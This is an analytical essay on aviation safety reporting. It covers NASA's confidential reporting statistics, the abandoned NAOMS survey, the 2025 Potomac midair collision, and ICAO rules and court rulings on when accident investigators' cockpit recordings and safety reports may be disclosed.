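NASA received 106,087 confidential reports from people in American aviation in 2023, and AIN (2025), an aviation trade publication, put the average for 2025 at 11,000 a month, or about 130,000 a year. By April 2026 the total since 1976 had passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53 per cent of the 8,846 reports NASA received in February 2026. Controllers sent 266, or 3 per cent, about the same share as in March 1996, so the drop in their reporting after the 1979 compromise seems to have lasted.

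In fifty years NASA has sent out more than 8,150 alert messages, about one for every 280 reports, but that total doesn't show how many hazards were fixed. The closest measure of success is the share of alerts that drew a reply, which an old version of the NASA programme briefing puts at between 24 and 36 per cent in each year from 1999 to 2006. Manufacturers seem to have lowered the rate, since other recipients replied to between 32 and 82 per cent. Some recipients may reply without changing anything, and others may fix a hazard without replying, so the share of alerts that led to action could be higher or lower than the reply rate.

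### A chart corrected in 2023

One of the 2023 alerts concerned Gipper, a radio beacon in the Chicago control centre's airspace. Aircraft waiting near a beacon fly a holding pattern, a racetrack-shaped loop with a published direction. NASA learned that the direction at Gipper was unclear and sent a For Your Information notice to the FAA. The FAA's charting office found that the pilots' and controllers' charts did not match. A crew and a controller who each followed their own chart correctly could have expected the aircraft to be in different places. The office replied that it was telling the Chicago centre and should have the charts corrected by 5 October.

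This alert had advantages that many others lack. The FAA could check the claim by looking at two documents, one office could correct the error, and nobody lost anything by the correction. Flight recorders probably would not have revealed the problem, because an aircraft that follows its own chart appears to be flying correctly.

Other alerts turn out to concern a single mistake. After a notice about ramp procedures at Charlotte, the airport found that a ramp controller had given a crew the wrong instructions, and said it was working with its controllers to keep this from happening again.

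### What a rise in reports means

Apart from being unverified, as NASA's *ASRS Database Online* reminds users, the reports come only from people who choose to send them. A pilot who fears a suspension has a strong reason to file, and one who never noticed his mistake cannot file at all. The number of reports therefore depends on three things:

reports = flights × errors per flight × share of errors that people report

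NASA counts only the reports it receives, and these can increase while errors decrease. In an invented example, pilots make 1,000 altitude errors in a year and report 20 per cent of them, so NASA receives 200 reports. The next year errors fall by a fifth to 800, but a union campaign persuades pilots to report 30 per cent of them, so NASA receives 240 reports, a fifth more than the year before.

NASA received 107,879 confidential reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a drop of 39 per cent. The number had almost recovered by 2023. Airlines flew far less in 2020, so neither the fall nor the recovery is much evidence of how dangerous any one flight was.

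Counts of events in the public database are also hard to interpret because analysts choose which reports go in. In 2008–2011 they selected an estimated 13 per cent, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and Connell later gave AOPA a figure of about 7 per cent. At those rates, if 1,000 pilots had reported the same kind of event every year, the number of those reports in the database would have fallen from 130 to 70 even if the event had remained just as common.

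A drop in reports is just as ambiguous. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for charter and business operators, received fewer reports in 2025. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation called this an encouraging sign that members' corrective actions were working, though it planned to watch for "reporting fatigue". In summer 2025 it had told operators that lower participation might be the reason, and AIN thought this the more likely explanation because the number of reports NASA received had stayed high.

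The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) recommends using its data to decide where to direct attention, but warns that they cannot yet measure how much the risk has changed. Altitude deviations and traffic conflicts have made up about 32 per cent of its reports for three years. This is good evidence that they trouble crews, but it does little to show whether crews are getting better at avoiding them.

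### The survey that was meant to supply the rates

NASA tried to fill this gap with the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), which it began in 1997. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of pilots, so the project did not depend on which pilots chose to write in. They asked how many hours and flights each pilot had flown in a recent period, and how often the pilot had experienced particular events, such as passenger disturbances, bird strikes and engine failures. NASA could divide the events by the flights to get a rate, and follow that rate from year to year to see whether a new technology or policy had made a difference.

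*Aviation Safety* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes plans to extend NASA's interviews to controllers, flight attendants and mechanics, and to have another body run the survey permanently. NASA reached only airline pilots and, in a smaller survey, private and other general aviation pilots. The interviews ran from April 2001 to December 2004. SpaceNews reported that 24,000 people took part and that each interview lasted 30 minutes. NASA never fully analysed the answers. In January 2007 it passed a web version of the survey to the Air Line Pilots Association, which did not plan to continue the original.

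By then the Associated Press had asked for the data under the Freedom of Information Act, and it tried for 14 months to get them. NASA refused, saying that release could "materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of, the air carriers", according to AVweb's *NASA Faces Congressional Inquiry Over Pilot Safety Survey*. On 22 October 2007 the AP reported that the survey had found near collisions and runway incidents to be far more common than anyone had recognised, and that NASA was suppressing the results to avoid frightening passengers and hurting airline profits.

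Nine days later, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, had to answer for the refusal before a House committee. He testified that he had learned of it only the previous week (Griffin, 2007, *Statement of Michael D. Griffin*). He disowned its wording and agreed to release the data by the end of the year (House Committee on Science and Technology, 2007), but he insisted on removing anything that could identify a pilot or disclose confidential commercial information.

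Griffin had good reason to protect the pilots, who had taken part on a promise of confidentiality. But NASA, an intermediary with no commercial stake of its own, had also cited the airlines' commercial welfare as a reason for secrecy, which was harder to justify. Nothing suggests that NASA exposed anyone who had filed a report with ASRS, but a pilot who hoped his report would lead to a public warning had reason to wonder whether it would.

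The Associated Press's findings were also shaky. In a statement published by SpaceRef, NASA's employees' union called the refusal improper but said that the press was reading a leaked subset of the data unscientifically. It cited Jon Krosnick, a Stanford professor who had testified at the hearing that the data needed statistical correction before anyone used them to estimate overall rates. For example, all four pilots in a near collision between two airliners could truthfully report the same event.

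The survey had deeper faults, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). Pilots of wide-body aircraft were overrepresented because of the list NASA sampled from and the way it chose names. Some questions asked for facts that a pilot could learn only from post-flight analysis. Many answers were implausibly large, and others were suspiciously round. A single wrong entry can badly distort a rate. If a thousand pilots together report 50 bird strikes in 100,000 flights, the rate is one in 2,000. If an interviewer enters 500 for a pilot who said 5, the total becomes 545 and the rate rises almost elevenfold.

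Some of the problems came from protecting pilots' confidentiality. The questionnaire did not link events to aircraft types, so nobody could tell whether a problem affected small regional jets or large airliners. NASA also grouped the interviews by year before publishing the data, which hid any change over a few months. The Council's committee worked only from this redacted version and advised against using the public data to estimate rates or trends.

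GAO's auditors judged the project more favorably than the Council did, calling it a successful proof of concept whose limitations a better-planned survey could overcome. Both verdicts can be right, since GAO was mainly judging the method and the Council was judging the numbers. Together they mean that the survey neither confirmed nor refuted the alarming story of October 2007, and that NASA gave up its best attempt to learn how many events its voluntary reports missed.

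### The collision at Reagan National Airport

At about 8.48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet was landing on runway 33, and the helicopter was flying along Route 4, a published helicopter route that follows the river's east bank and crosses the approach to that runway. Even a helicopter that kept to the bank and the 200-foot limit would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path.

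The records already held 15,214 close encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, in which the aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said in March 2025 that the figure came from a voluntary reporting system, according to FlightGlobal. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), attributes it to radar data. The investigators also searched the reporting systems, which held far fewer events. The table gives annual averages so that the different periods can be compared.

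| Record searched by the NTSB | Period | Airliner–helicopter events near the airport | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's ASRS database | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Airline pilots' reports to their companies' programmes | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports to the FAA's programme | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | 2 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 8 |
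| Radar, within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | about 4,700 |
| Radar, within 1,500 feet and 200 feet | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | about 26 |

The gap between 18 reports and 4,700 encounters a year exaggerates how much pilots left out. Many of the encounters were probably routine. Under visual separation, a pilot who can see the other aircraft may pass fairly close to it, and the radar counts do not show when crews were doing this. The closest encounters happened about 26 times a year, which is much nearer to the rate at which pilots reported close calls, although nobody has matched the two lists event by event. NASA's count of 33 also leaves out any reports its analysts did not select for the database.

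The reports described the danger well. Investigators read 13 of NASA's reports and found repeated complaints that controllers had not warned crews about helicopters, that one controller was doing two jobs, and that helicopters were flying too high. One supervisor described a helicopter at 800 feet where the limit was 200. In April 2024, nine months before the crash, a pilot approaching another runway reported a helicopter about 300 feet below that the controller had not mentioned, and suggested timing the two streams of traffic so that they did not meet. The NTSB found that several of these conditions were present on the night of the collision.

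Yet the reports were easy to overlook. The 85 from airline pilots were among 16,116 about the airport, or about one in 190. The pilots' and controllers' unions both had representatives on the committees that reviewed such reports, and neither union identified a raised risk of collision there. Pilots also cannot report what they do not notice. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners, and the Army unit that regularly flew the routes had no hazard reports about those routes on file. On the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened, 49 per cent of flights in a 13-month sample had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

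The radar data could have exposed this, but the FAA had not used them to track such encounters. Its automated system flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the staff who reviewed them classified none as a near midair collision. They mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, but under visual separation two aircraft can come dangerously close without breaking one. PSA Airlines collected its pilots' reports but had no access to the radar data.

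Confidentiality was part of why that information was scattered. Airlines contribute their reports to a pooled FAA programme on condition that it protects them, and even the NTSB has to ask the programme's board for permission to see the data. For this investigation, it received summaries of the pilots' reports with identities removed. Without that protection, airlines might contribute nothing, so opening the files would be a poor remedy. The NTSB instead recommended a public database of close encounters, which the FAA could build from radar data without exposing anyone who filed a report.

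People at the airport had understood the danger without such a database. After a near collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, controllers in the tower formed a working group and proposed moving or removing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport. Members recalled that senior managers did not explain why the FAA had not adopted the idea. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart as a warning, but the FAA refused because it used that term only for places on the ground.

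In its case summary, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB said the probable cause included the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review the routes and available data regularly, and its "failure to act on recommendations to mitigate the risk". The investigators also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the controllers' workload and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors. FAA officials admitted at the hearing that they had missed the warning signs.

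At Gipper, the FAA only had to correct a chart. Moving Route 4 would have meant redesigning how helicopters crossed some of the most crowded airspace in the country. Reports can prompt an easy fix almost by themselves, but a difficult one needs a manager willing to impose it, and the controllers who reported the danger in Washington could not compel a manager to act.

### Why accidents fell

Accidents in both commercial and general aviation have declined over the past 20 years while flight hours have risen, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation. Over a somewhat longer period, the number of reports NASA receives each year more than tripled, from roughly 30,000 in the mid-1990s. But the decline in accidents has several plausible causes besides reporting. Terrain-warning equipment alerts crews when they are flying towards high ground, the danger that killed everyone on TWA 514. Collision-avoidance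 equipment tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Simulators let crews practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage in the air, and more reliable engines cause fewer emergencies. All of these would have prevented some accidents even without confidential reporting.

Supporters of the system can reply that reports helped produce some of these improvements. NASA claims a part in the origins of collision-avoidance equipment and of crew resource management, the training that teaches crews to share information and question one another's decisions. It also claims considerable input into the 1981 rule that bars airline crews from non-essential conversation and tasks at critical stages of flight. The office that runs the system made these claims in an anniversary issue and did not try to estimate how much later the changes would have come without the reports.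 The claims are still plausible, because a pilot could admit in a confidential report that chatting made the crew miss an altitude.

The effect of equipment is easier to measure. NTSB investigators simulated the Washington collision with different systems on board. The jet's system could not order a climb or descent below 900 feet, so it gave the crew only a general traffic warning. When they simulated a newer system and allowed it to give such orders down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 per cent. Nobody can run the same test on the April 2024 report, because its effect would have depended on who read it and what they decided to do.

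NASA's own writers call the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". There is evidence that reports have exposed particular hazards that were then fixed, and that they explain human mistakes better than recordings do. That is a good reason to keep the system, but it does not show that confidential reporting caused the long fall in accidents. The better-documented causes probably account for more of it.

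## What may accident investigators keep secret, and when do courts overrule them?

NASA's promise to keep a reporter's name secret does not cover accidents. After a crash, investigators know who a surviving pilot is and will publish a report on what he did. ICAO's rules are meant to make him willing to talk to them anyway. Investigations exist to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, so ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2020) requires states to keep them separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings about blame, and limits what investigators may hand over to those proceedings.

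Courts decide who pays for a crash and whether anyone committed a crime, and they want the best evidence, which investigators often hold. ICAO requires investigators to keep certain records confidential unless an authority chosen by the state rules otherwise.

### The records ICAO protects

The strongest protection covers cockpit voice recordings, video from on board the aircraft and transcripts of either. It starts at the moment of the accident, whoever has the recorder. Paragraph 5.12 of the 2020 edition also covers the following records once they are in the investigators' custody or control:

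- statements that the investigators took from people
- communications between people involved in operating the aircraft
- medical or private information about people involved in the event
- recordings from air traffic control, and transcripts of them
- analysis and opinions by the investigators and by accredited representatives, the people whom other states appoint to take part
- the draft of the final report

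Paragraph 5.12 protects these records only when investigators hold them. If a captain describes his approach to an investigator and then to a police officer, it covers only the first account. The list omits the raw measurements from the flight data recorder, such as altitude and airspeed, but includes the investigators' analysis of them. ICAO recommends that states consider whether other records need the same protection.

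When someone asks investigators for a record that came from elsewhere, states must send the request to the original source if it is still available. For example, a lawyer who wants the controllers' side of a radio exchange would be referred to the air traffic control unit. ICAO also recommends that investigators keep only copies where possible, which leaves the originals with people whom a court can order to produce them in the ordinary way.

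Appendix 2 to the Annex extends the protection to the entire cockpit recording, so states must protect any crew complaints about the airline or talk about their families as well as the parts that explain the crash. The protection continues after the final report comes out.

States must also take measures to keep the recorded audio itself from the public. ICAO suggests passing laws, holding closed hearings, or encrypting or overwriting the recording before returning the recorder to its owner. None of these measures can undo a leak, which leaves the authority with little to protect.

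If accident investigators suspect unlawful interference with the flight, such as sabotage, they must tell the security authorities immediately, much as NASA must forward reports of crimes.

### The balancing test

Each state names one or more competent authorities to decide on requests for records. ICAO expects that a court may handle requests in civil and criminal cases, while a different body handles requests from the public. Even senior officials may have to ask a court. In 2015 the Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor, petitioned a court under British regulations to make the government give him and the police a flight recorder, according to ICAO's list of rulings.

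If someone requests a record for use in a criminal, civil, administrative or disciplinary case, then before weighing anything, the authority must be satisfied that the case depends on a material fact that nobody can determine without the record. A material fact here is a significant one that one party asserts and the other disputes.

Suppose passengers sue an airline, claiming that the crew ignored a warning about high ground. If the airline admits this, the parties have no dispute for the cockpit recording to settle, and the request for it fails. If the airline says the warning never sounded, the request probably fails too, because the flight data may show whether it did. But if the airline says the captain heard the warning and had a good reason to think it was false, the recording may be the only evidence of what he told his first officer. The request then passes, and the authority can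 go on to the balancing.

The authority weighs what disclosure or use of the record would achieve against the likely damage, at home and abroad, to the current investigation and future ones. ICAO lists nine factors to consider, including the purpose of the record, the consent of the people it concerns and any urgent need to prevent a serious risk to life. ICAO assigns no weights to these factors and allows the authority to consider other factors, so two careful judges could reach different answers on the same facts.

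The Annex doesn't explicitly assign the burden of proof. But secrecy is the default, and the authority must be satisfied that the record is necessary before it goes further, so a requester who offers no evidence should lose. ICAO notes that if the authority releases a record, it may need to run a separate test on whether the recipient can use it. For example, a judge could let both sides' lawyers listen to a recording while they prepare for trial and decide later whether a jury should hear it.

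A legislature can also do the weighing once for a whole class of cases, as Canada's has. Canadian law lets a court release a cockpit recording in some proceedings but prohibits its use in proceedings about a pilot's discipline or competence. An airline that wants to dismiss a captain over what he said in the cockpit cannot ask a judge to make an exception for a particularly bad case.

### Publishing the report

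Investigators must explain a crash publicly while withholding much of their evidence. ICAO allows them to include protected material in the final report or its appendices only if it is relevant to the analysis, and they must leave out the names of the people involved. A report can therefore state that the captain decided to continue after losing sight of the runway, and quote the words that show it, without releasing the audio.

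The state that leads the investigation sends a draft to the other states involved, which have 60 days to comment. All of them must keep the draft from the public so that they can first correct mistakes, including any that might damage the reputation of a person who did nothing wrong. The leading state must then publish the final report as soon as possible, and within twelve months if it can.

Paragraph 5.12 does not protect the published report, so lawyers can read the investigators' conclusions and may want to quote them in court. ICAO regards that use as contrary to the purpose of the investigation. It recommends that states consider holding a separate inquiry into blame, letting courts use the report's facts but not its analysis, or keeping the report out of cases about blame altogether. It also recommends that they consider exempting investigators from giving opinions on blame as witnesses.

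Canada bars the use of its investigators' findings to determine civil or criminal liability. This protects the investigators' work, but it also means that a judge cannot rely on the report's conclusion about, for example, why a crew landed short. The judge needs other evidence, and the best may be the recording on which the investigators based their conclusion.

The public accepts secrecy about the records partly because it gets the report in return. If a state publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is protecting its witnesses or itself. ICAO requires a state that misses the twelve-month target for the report to publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing its progress and any safety issues. If it doesn't do so within a reasonable time, other states in the investigation can ask for its consent to release their own statement on the safety issues.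 ICAO recommends that they treat 30 days of silence as permission, but they cannot publish if the state refuses. A state determined to withhold its findings, as some have been in political disputes, can therefore block the statement by refusing within 30 days.

### Air Canada Flight 624

Just after midnight on 29 March 2015, an Air Canada Airbus A320 from Toronto came in to land at Halifax in wind and snow. It cut through power lines, hit the snow-covered ground 740 feet short of the runway and slid to a stop, according to *Transportation Notes* from the Canadian law firm WeirFoulds. Of the 138 people on board, 25 went to hospital.

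Canada's Transportation Safety Board investigated the accident. It copied the cockpit recording, erased the recorder and returned it to the aircraft's owner, so the Board had the only copy. Its report gave causes and contributing factors without assigning blame. Meanwhile, some passengers brought a class action against the airline, its pilots, the airport, Airbus and others, claiming the defendants' negligence had caused the accident.

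Airbus, not the passengers, asked for the recording, for its defence and for its own claim against other defendants. The pilots had given evidence before the trial but could not remember several things, which Airbus listed in a chart for the judge. For example, they did not know whether they had received weather updates, or whether they had discussed using another runway or airport when they heard that visibility had fallen. The Board, the airline and the pilots all opposed release.

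Canadian law makes a cockpit recording privileged, so nobody has to produce it in legal proceedings without an order from a court or coroner. A court may order release if the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the importance of the privilege. The judge in Nova Scotia listened to the recording in private and, in December 2019, ordered the Board to release it. The provincial appeal court unanimously agreed, and the Board took the case to the Supreme Court of Canada.

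In *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll‑Byrne* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. Justice Nicholas Kasirer, for the majority, held that the party who wants the recording has to show why the privilege should give way. Showing that the recording is relevant and reliable isn't enough, since almost any cockpit recording would be. Courts should consider how important the gaps in the other evidence are and whether something else could fill them. For example, pilots might remember more after reading the Board's report. The majority accepted the judge's finding that only the recording could fill the gaps in this case, because what the pilots knew and said before landing was central to whether they had been negligent.

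A court must weigh this against the effect of release on pilots' privacy and on safety, which depends on crews talking freely. Kasirer agreed that both matter, but noted that a judge can screen out personal conversations and that crews are not allowed to chat about personal matters below 10,000 feet anyway. He also said that conditions can limit the harm. The judge who ordered the release had allowed only the litigants and their experts, consultants, insurers and lawyers to have the recording, according to the Commercial Litigation Blog, and had ordered it destroyed after the case.

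The Canadian courts did not go through ICAO's nine factors one by one, but the facts can be sorted under them.

| ICAO's factor | Flight 624 | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Why the record exists | Investigators need it to find causes | Secrecy |
| What the requester wants it for | Defence and cross-claim in a negligence suit | Release, if a fair trial depends on it |
| Whose rights or interests release would harm | The pilots' privacy | Secrecy |
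| Consent | The pilots and the airline refused | Secrecy |
| Safeguards against wider disclosure | Limited access, then destruction | Release |
| Whether a summary or de-identified version is possible | The Board's report drew on the recording but could not settle liability | Unclear |
| Urgent need to prevent a serious risk to health or life | None | Secrecy |
| Sensitivity | Private talk at work | Secrecy |
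| Signs of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent | The passengers alleged negligence | Secrecy, unless the negligence was gross |

Most of the rows favour secrecy, but the court still ordered disclosure of the recording in the passengers' lawsuit. A court applying ICAO's list could have reached the same result, because it need not weigh the factors equally. But ICAO requires the requester to show necessity before the weighing starts, while the Canadian majority weighs necessity with the other factors, where it can outweigh several of them at once. A requester who barely shows that they need a record may therefore do better in Canada than under a strict reading of Annex 13.

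### The dissent

Justices Suzanne Côté and Russell Brown agreed with most of what the majority said about the test, but thought the Nova Scotia judge had not applied it. He had relied on a 2009 Ontario ruling about an Air France crash, quoting with approval its statement that a court hearing a class action should have information "as complete and reliable as possible". He had also written that he wanted a complete understanding of what the crew knew. Côté objected that every recording makes the evidence more complete, so a judge who accepts that reason will almost never refuse to release one.

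The majority conceded that the judge was wrong to give weight to the wish for a complete understanding, and that a class action deserves no more weight than any other lawsuit. It held that neither point had changed the result, because the judge had also found the recording necessary. Côté replied that the judge had never identified which of the pilots' forgotten facts only the recording could supply. She thought that giving any weight to one irrelevant consideration was enough to invalidate the decision.

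The dissenters found the same weakness in the treatment of the arguments for secrecy. The Ontario judge had called the pilots' concern for privacy "largely illusory", since the Board's public reports often describe what they said, and had dismissed as speculation the fear that release would inhibit cockpit conversation. The Nova Scotia judge adopted both passages. Kasirer read them as a judgement about how much weight these interests deserved in that case, where neither the airline nor the pilots had opposed release. Côté read them as a refusal to weigh the interests at all. On the words alone, her reading is stronger, although a judge who had given the interests more weight might also have ordered release.

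None of the Supreme Court judges had heard the recording, so the dissenters would have sent the case back to another judge in Nova Scotia. That would have meant more delay, and the accident was already more than seven years old.

The judges also disagreed about whether the Board may comment on the recording in private. The English text of the law tells the judge to "in camera, examine the on-board recording" and to give the Board a reasonable opportunity to comment on it. "In camera" means in private. Côté thought the comma meant that both steps happen in private, so the Board could speak to the judge without the public or the other parties present. Kasirer relied partly on the French text, which has no such comma and applies the words only to the examination. On his reading, the Board normally argues in open court, but a judge who needs help to understand the recording can invite it to speak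 privately.

This matters because the Board has to defend a secret without revealing it. It might want to tell a judge that a remark sounds careless only to someone who doesn't know the airline's procedures, but that would be hard to do in front of Airbus's lawyers without disclosing the remark. The majority thought the Board could argue its case adequately without describing the contents. The dissenters proposed that the Board notify the other parties and give them a summary without the privileged details, as it had offered to do.

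### Rulings elsewhere

In Canada a coroner, the official who inquires into unexplained deaths, can order the release of a cockpit recording. In England, the Senior Coroner for Norfolk tried to make accident investigators comply by issuing notices and fining the Chief Inspector, but the High Court quashed the notices and the fines, according to ICAO's list of rulings. The Scottish prosecutor had applied to a court instead of ordering the investigators to comply. The two British cases suggest that who weighs the benefits and harms of release can matter as much as how they weigh them. An official whose own inquiry would benefit from a record is badly placed to weigh the harm that releasing it might do to other people's inquiries.

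Spain's courts faced the question after Spanair Flight 5022 crashed on take-off from Madrid in August 2008, killing 154 people. In 2011 a Madrid court considered whether the Spanish investigators had to hand over, for a criminal case, the statements people had made to them and all the technical documents the parties had supplied. Secrecy matters most for records like those statements, because the people who made them could have said less. In a separate case, Spain's National High Court refused access to the Spanair investigation file, A-032/2008.

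Relatives may want the records for reasons other than money. After a helicopter crash in Ireland in 1999, a victim's family received the draft report and asked the High Court for all the records behind it, arguing that they could not comment properly without them. The argument is reasonable, but Annex 13 does little to address it. A state whose citizens died in a crash can appoint an expert to visit the scene and follow the investigation, but the expert sees only the factual information that the investigating state has approved for public release.

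ICAO's list contains 21 rulings, all from the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Spain, the United States and Ireland. It leaves out the Canadian Supreme Court's 2022 decision, although states may send ICAO their decisions for a public archive. The accompanying list of national laws covers 17 countries and the European Union, while ICAO has 193 member states. Many of the missing countries may have good laws that nobody submitted, and the EU's regulation covers all its members. But a pilot who flies to a country on neither list has no easy way to find out how a judge there would treat a recording of his voice.

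The lists also include agreements that French and Romanian investigators have made with their countries' justice authorities on working together after a crash. Such agreements can settle practical disputes before they reach court. For example, police and investigators may both want custody of a flight recorder. ICAO suggests that an officer of the judicial authority carry it to the laboratory, so that investigators can read it without breaking the chain of custody.

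### Would people say less?

The main argument for secrecy is that pilots and witnesses will be less candid if a court may later hear what they said. Investigators would then understand fewer crashes, and passengers on later flights would be less safe. ICAO describes this effect as likely, and the Canadian majority accepted that the argument has some merit.

Kasirer warned against overstating this effect, citing the doubt expressed in an earlier Canadian judgment that people become much less candid because of the "off-chance" that a lawsuit will expose what they said. Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in a million ends in an accident that leads to a lawsuit, and that a court releases the cockpit recording in half of those lawsuits. A pilot who makes 400 flights a year for 30 years makes 12,000 flights, so the chance that a court ever releases one of his recordings would be only 12,000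 ÷ 2,000,000, or 0.6 per cent. Crew members descending through snow also have an urgent reason to speak to each other, because they could die if they don't.

The figures don't refute the argument, because people act on what they believe about a rule, as the US pilots' union did when its president misread the FAA's plan in 1979. One notorious recording on the evening news could make crews more guarded than the figures justify and lead their unions to resist new cockpit recorders.

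The Board offered some evidence that pilots react to disclosure. Its representative said investigators had seen several cases in recent years in which pilots might have erased or overwritten recordings, though nobody knew whether they had meant to. The Board also said that crews in New Zealand might have disabled their recorders after a court ruling there. The majority rejected this argument on principle, because the law should not grant people a privilege to keep them from breaking the law. It also found the argument implausible and undocumented.

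That is a sound reason for a judge to ignore the threat, but it doesn't settle whether pilots would carry it out. Investigators who find a blank recording have lost the evidence whether or not the pilot was entitled to erase it. The Ontario judge in the Air France case noted that some countries routinely publish transcripts of cockpit recordings. Comparing how often recordings are missing in those countries and in stricter ones would fairly test the Board's claim, provided that the aircraft and recorders were similar. The court had no such comparison before it.

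The candour argument is stronger for interviews than for cockpit recordings, because a witness can withhold information, while a recorder runs whether or not the pilots want it to. A mechanic who suspects that he left a bolt loose might tell an investigator but would be foolish to tell a prosecutor. If he learns that prosecutors can get the investigator's notes, he will probably ask for a lawyer, and the investigators may never hear about the bolt. The 2022 ruling concerned only a recording, so it is weak authority for releasing witness interviews.

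The strongest argument for disclosure is that secrecy can defeat a just legal claim. In 1981, a Canadian commission on aviation safety, chaired by the judge Charles Dubin, warned that an absolute privilege could deprive an injured passenger of the only evidence of what caused the accident. People who trusted an airline with their lives have a strong claim to know what its crew did, and a court that decides without that evidence may make the wrong party pay.

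Defenders of secrecy can answer that the recording is seldom the only evidence, since lawyers can also use the flight data, the wreckage and the controllers' tapes, and question the crew under oath. That argument is strong when the dispute is about a broken part but weak when it is about what the crew knew, as at Halifax, because no other instrument records their reasoning. The Halifax request was also less sympathetic than Dubin's example, since a manufacturer wanted the recording partly to pursue a claim against other defendants. The majority's test does not distinguish between the two cases, and probably cannot, because a company is also entitled to a fair trial.

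Limited release partly meets both concerns. In the Halifax case, the litigants got the recording but the public did not. This works as long as the lawyers keep to their conditions and either the case settles or the judge controls what is heard in court. It works less well for criminal charges, which Kasirer noted may involve different interests, though he declined to say more. The pilot has much more to lose in a criminal case, and the public has a much greater interest in the truth if he crashed on purpose. ICAO's ninth factor lets an authority consider signs of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent, but national law decides where ordinary negligence becomes gross. In a country that draws that line low, a pilot who makes an honest mistake has less protection than the wording of the Annex suggests.

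### What changes in 2028

The twentieth amendment to Annex 13, due in November 2028, responds to investigations that states delayed, cut short or left without a final report, according to Aviation News Online's *ICAO tightens accident investigation rules to boost transparency and independence*. It gives states clearer guidance on what to do when a real or perceived conflict of interest could undermine confidence in their findings. They can hand the investigation to another state or a regional body, invite outside observers and publish verified updates. They should also communicate better with victims and their families.

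Some of this repeats older rules. States could already delegate an investigation, and ICAO already recommended that they publish established facts during the first year. The 2020 edition also required states to give investigators unrestricted access to evidence without delay, and the amendment reinforces this requirement because the old wording was unclear. The guidance on conflicts of interest appears to be the more substantial change, particularly for a government that has to investigate its own air force or air traffic controllers.

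The reported changes concern the duty to tell the public what happened in exchange for keeping some records secret. None of them alters the balancing test or shortens the list of protected records. If states publish verified facts early, families and journalists will have less reason to demand the raw recordings. But the amendment relies on optional measures where a suspicious public would want obligations, and a state can apparently still decline to invite an observer.

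## What does ICAO's Annex 19 protect, and what does it leave exposed?

Annex 13 protects records only when there is an accident or incident to investigate. Most of what the industry knows about danger comes from flights that landed normally. Annex 19 covers that material, both the reports that pilots, controllers and mechanics send in and what analysts learn from them. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), a letter to governments, contains the wording that becomes applicable on 26 November 2026. Its Appendix 3 sets out the principles that states must put into their own law.

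### Data, information and sources

Safety data are facts or values collected from aviation that could help maintain or improve safety, such as the speed of one aircraft as it crossed the start of a runway. Safety information is what analysts produce by processing the data, for example a chart showing that an airline's crews land too fast on that runway more often than on others. A source is a person or organisation that supplied the material, such as the captain who reported his own fast landing or the airline that passed his report to the regulator.

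Annex 19 requires states to protect material from voluntary reporting systems, but only recommends the same protection for reports that the law compels people to file. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* explains that some countries protect compulsory reports less because people have to file them anyway, while others protect both kinds equally because a frightened reporter can obey the law and still leave things out. The second argument is stronger, because a law can make a pilot report that he came too close to another aircraft but can't easily make him add that he was looking at his phone.

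### What the ban covers

Under Appendix 3, states must ensure that nobody uses protected material in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against employees, operational personnel or organisations. They must also prevent its public disclosure and its use for anything except maintaining or improving safety. As written, these rules go much further than section 91.25 of the FAA's regulations, because they also restrict employers, prosecutors and people who sue, while section 91.25 binds only the FAA. But pilots can rely on the ban in court only as far as their country's law has adopted it.

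The Annex restricts what people may do with a report but does not excuse the conduct it describes. If a pilot reports that he climbed through his assigned altitude, and the controller who saw it on radar separately reports him to the regulator, nothing in Appendix 3 cancels the penalty, whereas the FAA's waiver might.

States may also use protected material for "preventive, corrective or remedial action" to make flying safer, without invoking an exception to the ban. According to the manual, this can include suspending or revoking a licence. It gives the example of a controller who reports that he briefly lost consciousness at work. No aircraft came too close to another, and his report is the only evidence of the incident. His employer may have to take him off duty while doctors examine him, and he may have to retire. ICAO says he should not lose money or reputation as a result, and that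 if he were simply dismissed, others in his position would probably stay silent.

A regulator must be able to show that such an action has a safety purpose and a safety effect. This requirement protects people from a regulator who only wants to punish them, but it does little for a pilot whose honest report shows that he is no longer fit to fly. ICAO concedes that he may see the loss of his licence as a punishment. He would run less risk by reporting to NASA, which would not tell the regulator who he was.

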